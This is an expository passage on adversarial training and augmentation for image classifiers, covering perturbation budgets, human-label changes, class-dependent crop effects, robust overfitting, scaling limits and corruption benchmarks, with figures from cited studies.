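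Dataset size seems to matter mainly relative to network size. AdvProp improved accuracy on ImageNet, so a large dataset is not enough to make adversarial examples harmful. Its gains grew with the network, from at most 0.4 points for EfficientNets smaller than B4 to at least 0.6 for those larger than B4. Xie and colleagues attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, which fits the early MNIST result, where the larger network overfitted and gained the most. Small networks have less room to overfit and more difficulty fitting the perturbed images.

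Normalisation determines how much the adversarial images interfere with the clean ones. Xie and colleagues measured the mismatch by running clean test images through the auxiliary normalisation layers instead of the main ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for EfficientNet-B0 and by 1.9 for B7, with the rest of the network unchanged. Normalisation can only have this effect in networks where it mixes statistics across images, so it doesn't explain the losses in the linear regression above, which has no normalisation.

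The direction of the perturbation matters most when the test images come from the same source as the training images, because changes that follow the data manifold produce plausible new examples, while pixel changes mostly produce noise absent from the test set. Under distribution shift, the test inputs already lie off the training manifold, and tolerance to odd patterns can be useful. That would explain why AdvProp gained 0.7 points on ordinary photographs and 7.0 on the hard ones in ImageNet-A, and why perturbations that don't resemble bird sounds helped so much on bird recordings from noisy sites. None of these experiments varied the budget, the amount of data, the normalisation and the direction together, so their separate contributions are still unknown.

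## How large the neighbourhood should be

If a prescribed neighbourhood is too small, the copies in it are nearly identical to the original and add little to ordinary training. If it is too large, it includes inputs whose true label differs from the original's, and the model learns wrong answers. Bouyahia and colleagues face the same trade-off and advise a moderate group diameter, but they don't say how far from an example the true label changes, and that distance varies between examples.

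Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shows that too large a neighbourhood can reduce accuracy. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared four training methods with perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels and again with up to 16. Accuracy on clean images fell by between 5 and 16 points at the larger size. With projected gradient training it fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, but accuracy under an attack of size 16 rose from 15.8% to 26.7%. With TRADES, both fell, from 80.5% to 75.3% on clean images and from 19.3% to 10.1% under attack. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this to conflicting targets, because at 16 levels a perturbed frog can look partly like a deer but is still labelled a frog.

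The loss of clean accuracy persists in recent work. *SORA* (2026), a fast form of adversarial training that adapts the attack's step size, reached 87.9% clean accuracy with a budget of 4 levels, 79.9% with 8, 72.2% with 12 and 67.7% with 16. These figures alone don't show that labels changed, since a shortage of data could also cause the decline. Distances between images of different classes and people's judgements of perturbed images provide further evidence on whether labels changed.

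### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched each of four image datasets for the closest pair of images with different labels, measuring distance in the maximum norm with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Neighbourhoods around two images overlap only if the budget exceeds half the distance between them. The last column gives this half-distance for the closest training pair.

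| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Largest budget without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

Apart from a few images, the usual perturbation budgets are well below the limit, though the margin is much smaller for SVHN than for the other datasets. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images. Two are copies of one image with different labels, and the third is very noisy. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet classes, had a few similar cases.

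Yang and colleagues infer that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on such data. Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and that the classifier chooses the class whose nearest member is closest. An input that an attacker has moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still gets it right. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size 0.031 leaves an image at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in image classification. Tsipras and colleagues proved a trade-off for an artificial problem whose classes overlap, whereas the classes in these datasets do not.

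The argument has gaps because the theorem concerns every image that a class could contain, while the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Adding images could reduce the smallest distance between classes but not increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that closer pairs must be rare if none appeared in the test sets.

The theorem also assumes complete knowledge of each class, so it doesn't show how to find the classifier. With only the training images, its rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which works poorly on photographs. In the same study, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised a TRADES network's clean accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4% and its robust accuracy from 46.6% to 49.0%. Standard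 training reached 93.8% on clean images, so most of the gap in clean accuracy remained.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that, over a range of attack sizes, no classifier can achieve the best guaranteed rates of improvement in both ordinary and robust error as the data grow. These guarantees have to hold across a family of distributions, so the result doesn't rule out a classifier with low ordinary and robust error on one well-separated dataset.

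Finally, a neighbourhood can contain no other image from the dataset and still contain an image that people would label differently.

### Label changes inside the budget

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to MNIST images that alter the true label but not the model's answer. An ordinary adversarial example does the reverse, changing the model's answer but not the true label.

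For each test digit, their program looked for the closest match among slightly rotated and shifted training digits of other classes. It then altered the test digit to resemble that match within the budget. The program made 100 images for each budget, and a member of the team edited another 50 digits by hand.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. A digit's label counted as changed if at least 70% of its labellers agreed on the same new label. Labellers agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits.

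| Change to the digit | Share of images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |
| About 25 pixels, each by any amount, by program | 55% |

Neighbourhoods of differently labelled MNIST images begin to overlap at a budget of 0.37. Even at a budget of 0.3, the program changed the label of a fifth of the digits, so separation between the images in a dataset doesn't guarantee that a budget preserves labels.

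Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the images whose labels had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of the 21 images, and a network adversarially trained with that budget gave it for none. At 0.4, the two networks gave the new label for 51% and 16% of 37 images, although 0.4 exceeds the second network's training budget. The samples are small, but all five robust models did worse than the ordinary network on every set of program-made images. The larger the budget used in adversarial training, the worse networks did on this test.

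One model's designers had proved that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the 100 program-made images that stayed within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched them 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it treats the original label as correct even where people see a different digit. Robust accuracy has the same flaw whenever the allowed change is large enough to alter the correct label.

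Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so ambiguous digits of this kind rarely appear in the test set. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the perturbed training digits brought the robust networks closer to human judgement, but the networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

Photographs have a similar problem at a much smaller budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 brightness levels, which Addepalli and colleagues describe as imperceptible. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small human study that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label. People would therefore score only about 90% by the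 usual measure, compared with 74% for the best network. The paper's formulas for how robust accuracy grows with data and model size also level off near 90%.

The budget here, 0.031, is less than a third of the CIFAR-10 limit in the table of distances. Balls of radius 0.031 around the dataset's images don't overlap, but some contain images that people would put in another class.

A smaller budget doesn't fully solve the problem, because the size of a pixel change is a poor measure of its effect on meaning. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the bird visible. A model trained with a budget below 19 may misclassify the noisy image, and a model that is robust at a larger budget must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

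The trainer cannot simply find a better measure of distance first, because finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. If a measure always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would never make a mistake.

### Crops that help most classes and harm some

Ordinary augmentation also requires choosing a neighbourhood size. A random resized crop cuts out part of a photograph and enlarges it to the standard size. The trainer sets the smallest share of the image that a crop may keep, and lowering this minimum makes the neighbourhood larger.

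Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, lowered the minimum area of random crops from 100% to 8% of the image on ImageNet and trained 20 ResNet-50 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on the class "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. The harm can carry over to new tasks. When they reused the networks to classify species in another dataset, accuracy on one class fell from 70% to 30%.

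A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that crops had helped in 4.5% of the classes at the 95% confidence level and in 2.6% at the 99% level. Chance could produce up to 5% at the 95% level and 1% at the 99% level, so the result at the 99% level is more convincing. The effect was much weaker in newer architectures. At the 99% level, the test rejected the hypothesis in 0.7% of classes for a Vision Transformer and in none for a ConvNeXt.

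To see where crops destroy the label, Balestriero and colleagues tested six trained networks on crops of different sizes. On average, accuracy began to fall only when the crop kept less than about 30% of the image. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at about 50%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' affinity measure would not show this variation because it averages over all classes.

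When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping harms, accuracy on those classes still fell as the crops on the other classes became stronger.

In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that much of the reported harm came from ImageNet's labels. Each image has a single official label, even if it shows several objects or fits two classes equally well. When they rescored the networks with labels that list every plausible answer, the average accuracy drop on the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and the number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37. Under the new labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest crops, so the reported harm to that class was largely an artefact of the original labels.

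They also sorted the confusions that strong crops made worse. About 53% were between similar but distinct classes, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard, and 16% were between nearly identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10% were between classes with no close connection in meaning, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

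They argue that the remedy failed because the neighbourhoods of other classes can reduce a class's accuracy. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but still carry the label "car". The network then learns to call wheels cars, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Leaving the wheel images uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading copies come from the car images.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for the classes that the network wrongly predicted more often because of strong crops. For each, they chose the crop setting with the fewest mistakes, counting both images wrongly assigned to the class and images of the class that the network missed.

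| Crop policy, ResNet-50 on ImageNet | All classes | 50 harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crops everywhere | 76.79% | 53.93% | 77.99% |
| Mild crops everywhere | 74.65% | 59.11% | 75.47% |
| No random crops for harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% | 77.85% |
| Adjusted crops for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.68% | 56.34% | 77.75% |

Adjusting the crop size for 5% of the classes recovered 2.4 points of accuracy on the harmed classes and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 points. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the team chose the classes and crop sizes based on mistakes on validation images. The adjustment also recovered less than half as much accuracy on the harmed classes as using mild crops for every class.

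Augmentations other than cropping also have uneven effects across classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that combine images, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that mixup can worsen confusion between related classes in CIFAR-100. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a training method that narrows the gaps between classes on five datasets.

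### A budget for each example

Adversarial training can adjust the neighbourhood more finely, because an attack on each image shows how far it is from the model's decision boundary. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) argue in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that a model can't be robust within the same radius around every image. In their example, the ball of radius 8 around a bird photograph contains images of deer. This can be true despite the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because the deer images are possible photographs that don't appear in the training set.

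The method stores a budget for every training image and updates it on each pass through the data. Suppose the current budget is 8 levels and the adjustment step is 2. The program first attacks with a budget of 10. If the network still answers correctly, the proposed budget is 10. If not, the program attacks with 8, and proposes 8 if the network answers correctly or 6 if it doesn't. The stored budget then moves part of the way towards the proposed value. If the network already gets an image wrong without an attack, the program trains on the clean version.

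The table compares this method with a uniform budget. The attacks use a budget of 8 on CIFAR and 16 on ImageNet.

| Data and network | Clean, uniform | Clean, adaptive | Robust, uniform | Robust, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% | 87.26% | 42.36% | 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% | 91.34% | 44.84% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% | 63.90% | 19.91% | 17.11% |
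| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% | 68.80% | 25.49% | 24.36% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50.99% | 62.71% | 35.82% | 22.72% |

On CIFAR, the method recovered between a third and a half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, with little change in robustness. On ImageNet, it gained almost 12 points of clean accuracy but lost 13 points of robustness at the largest attack size. It was more robust than the uniform method against attacks of size 4 (61.5% versus 50.9%).

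In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) drop the fixed budget and try to increase each example's distance from the decision boundary. For each correctly classified example, the program runs an attack, then searches along the attack's direction for the point where the prediction changes. It trains on that point, which pushes the boundary outwards, until the distance exceeds a cap. In the linear example with a score margin of 0.4, the boundary is 0.08 away, so the program would train at distance 0.08, whereas with a fixed budget of 0.1 it would train on a point beyond the boundary.

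They prove that training on the nearest boundary point increases an example's distance from the boundary if the training step is small enough. If a fixed budget exceeds that distance, an update can lower the loss at the attacked point and still bring the boundary closer. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with Euclidean attacks, 37.8% of 500 sampled training images were still within 0.05 of the boundary after fixed-budget training, compared with 20.4% after training with their method.

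The next table shows CIFAR-10 results under the maximum norm, with budgets, caps and attack sizes in brightness levels.

| Training method | Clean | Attack of size 8 | Attack of size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed budget 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| Fixed budget 24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Margin training, cap 12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
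| Margin training, cap 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

Fixed-budget training fell to chance level with a budget of 24, while margin training still worked with a cap of 32. The main advantage of margin training is that a poor choice of cap does much less damage than a poor choice of budget. It didn't beat TRADES at attack size 8.

Both rules measure the distance to the model's own boundary, which may be far from where the true label changes. A small budget can therefore mean that an image is ambiguous or only that the network has trouble classifying it. Balaji and colleagues have to train with a uniform budget for the first few passes, because an untrained network fails on nearly every image, which would shrink the budgets rapidly. In the examples they show, images with small final budgets tend to look ambiguous, so the rule seems to track the true label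 to some extent. On easy images, margin training has no comparable safeguard and keeps pushing the boundary outwards until the margin reaches the cap.

More recent methods have made limited use of this idea. Wang and colleagues' robust-alignment method weakens the attack on images close to the decision boundary. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) also aims to improve the balance between accuracy and robustness, but its experiments use a standard budget of 8 pixel levels for every image.

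### Softer labels for distant copies

Another option is to keep a large neighbourhood but make the label less certain towards its edge. For ordinary augmentation, *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) lowers the probability assigned to the original class more for copies that have been altered more strongly. A variant reduces the copy's weight in the loss instead. *CAT* (2020) applies the idea to adversarial training in which each example $i$ has its own budget $\epsilon_i$. It moves a share $c\,\epsilon_i$ of the label away from the original class, where $c$ is a constant, so examples with larger budgets get softer labels.

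*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) varies the label within a single example's neighbourhood. The method finds an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ and extends it to a more distant point, $x + \gamma\delta$, with $\gamma \ge 1$. It then trains on a random point on the line between $x$ and that point, with a label that becomes softer with distance from $x$. With ten classes, for example, the label might give the true class 90% at the original image and 50% at the far end. Halfway along, the true class would get 70% and each of the other nine 3.3%. Lee and colleagues report substantially better robustness on four image datasets and a smaller loss of accuracy on clean images.

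This rule spreads the removed probability evenly over the other classes, although a frog that has started to look like a deer should lose probability mainly to "deer". Addepalli and colleagues use the network's own predictions to decide where it should go. Up to three quarters of the maximum budget, they train in the usual way. Beyond that, they alternate between two kinds of perturbed image. One comes from an attack with a penalty for visible change, and the network learns to treat it like the original. The other comes from an unrestricted attack, and its target is

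$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x + \hat\delta),$$

where $\hat\delta$ is a perturbation at least as large as the maximum budget and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the original prediction. If the network gives the original frog a 90% probability of being a frog and the heavily perturbed version 30%, the target with $\alpha = 0.5$ is 60%.

This assumes that the network's prediction is a reasonable substitute for a person's. Addepalli and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that strong attacks on a robust network tend to produce images that look to people like another class. They report better results than standard adversarial training, TRADES and a method that also perturbs the weights, at budgets of 8 and 16 on CIFAR-10.

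## Robustness inside and outside the trained neighbourhood

Adversarial training uses the neighbourhoods of the training images, but robust accuracy measures how well the network handles the neighbourhoods of images it has never seen. Even with a well-chosen perturbation budget, an adversarially trained network can resist attacks on most of its CIFAR-10 training images but only about half of the test images.

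### Robust overfitting

Long training usually does an ordinary image classifier little harm, even after it fits every training image. In adversarial training, by contrast, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images rises only until shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). It then falls for the rest of the run, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps climbing. They observed this effect, called robust overfitting, on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

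The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues reported that early stopping alone matched the gains of almost every newer variant of adversarial training. Extra penalties and data augmentation, tried one at a time, did not do much better. Results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels, the early-stopped network has a robust accuracy of 53.42%, the TRADES network 53.08% and the original network of Mądry and colleagues 44.04%, although the early-stopped network is larger than the other two.

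Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, traced much of the decline to a minority of the training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified each one during training. After the learning-rate cut, robust accuracy stayed level on the easiest 10,000 images but started to rise on the hardest 10,000, just when it started to fall on the test images.

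The network seems to memorise these hard images. When Lee and colleagues left the hardest 5,000 out of training, robust accuracy on them was about 0%, and when they included them, it reached up to 100%. The 0% is partly a result of selection, because the team picked the images for being hard, but the 100% shows that a network can become robust around an image without learning a rule that predicts its label.

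Adversarial training on hard images also produces poor robustness. Training on only the hardest 10,000 images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 39.56% for the easiest 10,000. The lower figure is worse than guessing among ten classes. With ordinary training, the hardest 10,000 gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost the same as the easiest 10,000.

Removing the hardest 10,000 images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but cut clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. The best number to remove depends on the budget, so Lee and colleagues recommend keeping the hard images and softening each one's label in proportion to its difficulty.

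Robust overfitting is avoidable in theory. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove that a simplified transformer can fit all of its adversarial training examples and still have a robust test error near zero if the signal is strong enough and the perturbation budget is moderate. But the proof assumes that the number of input dimensions is far larger than the square of the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition. With its 50,000 training images, it would need far more than 2.5 billion input dimensions, and it has 3,072. The team's experiments on CIFAR-10 were nevertheless consistent with the theory.

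### Why robustness takes more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm. In their model, the examples in each class follow a bell curve in many dimensions. A single example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

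A numerical example shows why. Suppose the inputs have 10,000 coordinates, each averaging $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. Training flips the sign of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. With one training example, this classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new inputs, because the noise in the 10,000 coordinates largely cancels out.

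An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise and their average absolute size is about 4.1. The attack then lowers the score by about 20,000, while a typical correct input scores only 10,000, so the classifier fails almost every time. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise, so the average absolute weight falls to 1.5 and the attack lowers the score by 7,500. The classifier is then right under attack more than 99% of the time. Random noise in the input does less harm than an attack because it cancels across coordinates, whereas an attacker can exploit every error in the weights at once.

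In a more extreme construction from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, each input has 23 coordinates for a training set of 50,000 examples. The first 22 are $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can predict the label from that sign alone, but an attacker can set the tiny number to zero.

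A robust classifier must therefore learn the arbitrary function, which has about 4.2 million possible inputs. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them and gives no information about the rest. No training method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy averaged over all such functions, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists. The labels of photographs aren't arbitrary, so the shortage of training data is milder for them. But the paper reports that a network can classify CIFAR-10 images well from directions that contain only a tiny part of the images' variation. Those directions help clean accuracy, but a small perturbation can overwrite the information in them.

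### Training on generated images

If a lack of data limits robustness, more images should help, and they have helped a great deal. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results on RobustBench for one network design, the WideResNet-70-16, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels.

| Training images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
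| Extra real photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated, newer diffusion model | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training recipes also changed over these years, so the images don't account for all of the improvement. But the last two rows suggest that the quality of the images matters as much as their number. RobustBench lists the networks trained on generated images as using no extra data, so the gains from those images must come from the generator's assumptions, as they did in ordinary training.

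Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the share of generated images and kept the rest of the training recipe fixed. Trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, their transformer had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. When 90% of the images were generated, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. Training on generated images alone was almost as good, at 94.4% and 73.6%. The team didn't use early stopping, so part of the 17-point gain in robust accuracy probably came from the generated images preventing robust overfitting.

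### The best results so far

The highest reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels appears to be 74.97%, from a larger transformer that Wu and colleagues trained for five times as long as their standard run. Its clean accuracy is 95.76%. The attack was AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use the network's gradients.

The top entry on RobustBench, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, has 73.71% accuracy under attack. The MeanSparse add-on raised the network's score to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the add-on lowered it to 73.10%, below its score without the add-on. An adapted attack also lowered another defence's score from 71.28% to 64.20%. RobustBench therefore ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The transformer by Wu and colleagues has no such add-on, so its score is less likely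 to be inflated.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4 levels, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.0%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with a network of about a billion parameters trained on more than a billion captioned web images. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, followed by a short stage with full-size images and three-step attacks. In tests on a smaller network, the shrunken images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points. The best ImageNet network on RobustBench scores 62.12%, but it also uses MeanSparse, so its true robustness may be lower.

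Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the networks on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture. The robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

### Scaling and the ceiling

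Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas to 233 combinations of network and dataset to predict how far larger networks and more generated data could take CIFAR-10. One of the formulas is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $L$ is the loss on attacked test images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, while $B$ and $E$ fall as the generated images become more like real ones. The first two terms shrink with scale, but $E$ stays however large the network and the dataset become.

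The formulas were useful at current scales. By their estimate, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, scored 71.59%, compared with the larger network's 70.69%. A network trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated images, set the record of 73.71%.

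At much larger scales, the formulas' predictions level off at the ceiling near 90% described earlier. Getting close to it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips, even with perfect generated data. Training the record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude.

The human study gives the ceiling some independent support. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network misclassified, and the team judged that 727 no longer showed their original class. In 39% of those cases, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. The estimate for people is also about 90%, but it rests on only three people and assumes that they would correctly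 classify every image that the network did. The match between the two ceilings could therefore be a coincidence.

### Transfer between norms

The simplest change that training did not include is an attack measured in a different norm. The neighbourhood used for ImageNet is a cube in which each colour value can move by 4 levels, or 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest Euclidean ball inside it also has a radius of 0.0157. The standard Euclidean attack has a budget of 2, 127 times as large, so classifying correctly throughout the cube guarantees almost nothing against it.

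The ImageNet network by Wang and colleagues beat earlier networks trained with the maximum norm by about 14 points under Euclidean attacks and about 13 points under attacks that limit the sum of the changes. Both gains are at least as large as its 11.4-point gain under the attack it was trained to resist.

Some transfer is expected. If an attacker spreads a Euclidean change of length 2 evenly over the 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet photograph, each value moves by only 0.005, well inside the cube. The attack leaves the trained neighbourhood only when it concentrates the change on fewer pixels. The attacker can do this, and the larger network still did better.

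Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with the maximum norm, was still highly vulnerable to Euclidean attacks and to attacks that change only a few pixels. It was also not much more robust than a network whose input pixels are rounded to black or white. Rounding undoes any change of up to 0.3 to a pixel that is nearly black or nearly white, but it can't undo a few pixels flipped from black to white. A network can therefore resist maximum-norm attacks on MNIST with a trick that has little to do with the shapes of digits. The trick doesn't work on photographs, because they have pixels of every shade.

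### Noise, fog and frequency

Corruption benchmarks measure robustness to changes that no attacker has chosen. The standard ones, ImageNet-C and its smaller relative CIFAR-10-C, come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, and apply each corruption at five levels of severity. For ImageNet-C, the error score for a corruption $c$ is

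$$\text{CE}_c = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the network's error rate at severity $s$ and AlexNet is an early image classifier. The overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions, so a network that does as badly as AlexNet scores 100.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, studied why training against one corruption can make another worse. Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail. They added waves of equal strength to the test images, one at a time, and recorded the network's error rate for each frequency.

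An ordinary network made errors at nearly all frequencies except the lowest. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images and adversarial training both made networks more robust to high-frequency waves and less robust to low-frequency ones. On the corruption benchmark, both methods likewise improved performance on noise, which has much of its strength at high frequencies, and worsened it on fog and changes of contrast, which mostly affect low ones.

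One plausible explanation is that random noise hides fine detail first, because it is equally strong at all frequencies while natural photographs are strongest at low ones. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to rely more on the broad patterns that remain, and fog damages those patterns. Training on one neighbourhood can thus make a network less robust to other kinds of change.

### Varied augmentation and similarity to the test

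Yin and colleagues suggested using more varied augmentations to avoid the trade-off. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach. It sends an image through three chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating the image or reducing the number of colours. It averages the three results with random weights, then blends the average with the original. A consistency loss compares the original with two such blends. The team left out operations that resembled the test corruptions.

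The table gives the average error on CIFAR-10-C for the same small WideResNet under different kinds of training.

| Training method | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| CutMix | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2% |
| AutoAugment | 23.9% |
| Mixup | 22.3% |
| AugMix | 11.2% |

AugMix more than halved the error on corruptions that it hadn't used in training. On ImageNet, it lowered a ResNet-50's corruption score from 80.6 to 68.4 and its error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%.

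This looks like strong evidence that protection spreads to new kinds of change, but an operation can resemble a corruption without sharing its name. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured the resemblance. They describe each image transformation by the average change it makes to the features inside a trained network. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation policy and a corruption is then

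$$d = \min_{a \in S} \big\| \phi(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[\phi(c)] \big\|,$$

where $\phi$ gives the features of a transformation, $S$ is a large random sample of transformations from the policy, and the expectation is over random versions of the corruption.

The measure uses the closest sample because a varied policy can be useful even if most of its transformations are irrelevant. Suppose a corruption has features $(3, 0)$, one policy always produces $(1, 0)$, and another produces $(3, 0.2)$, $(-3, 1)$ and $(0, -4)$ equally often. The second policy's average is further from the corruption than the first's, but its nearest sample is only 0.2 away, compared with 2 for the first. A network trained on the second policy occasionally trains on a sample very close to the corruption, which is apparently enough to improve its robustness.

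Mintun and colleagues found that a small minimal sample distance correlates strongly with low error on the corruption. They then built ten corruptions to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, and several recent augmentation methods did considerably worse on them. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C therefore comes from training on changes that happen to resemble the test corruptions, even when the methods' designers tried to avoid this.

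### Small budgets against common corruptions

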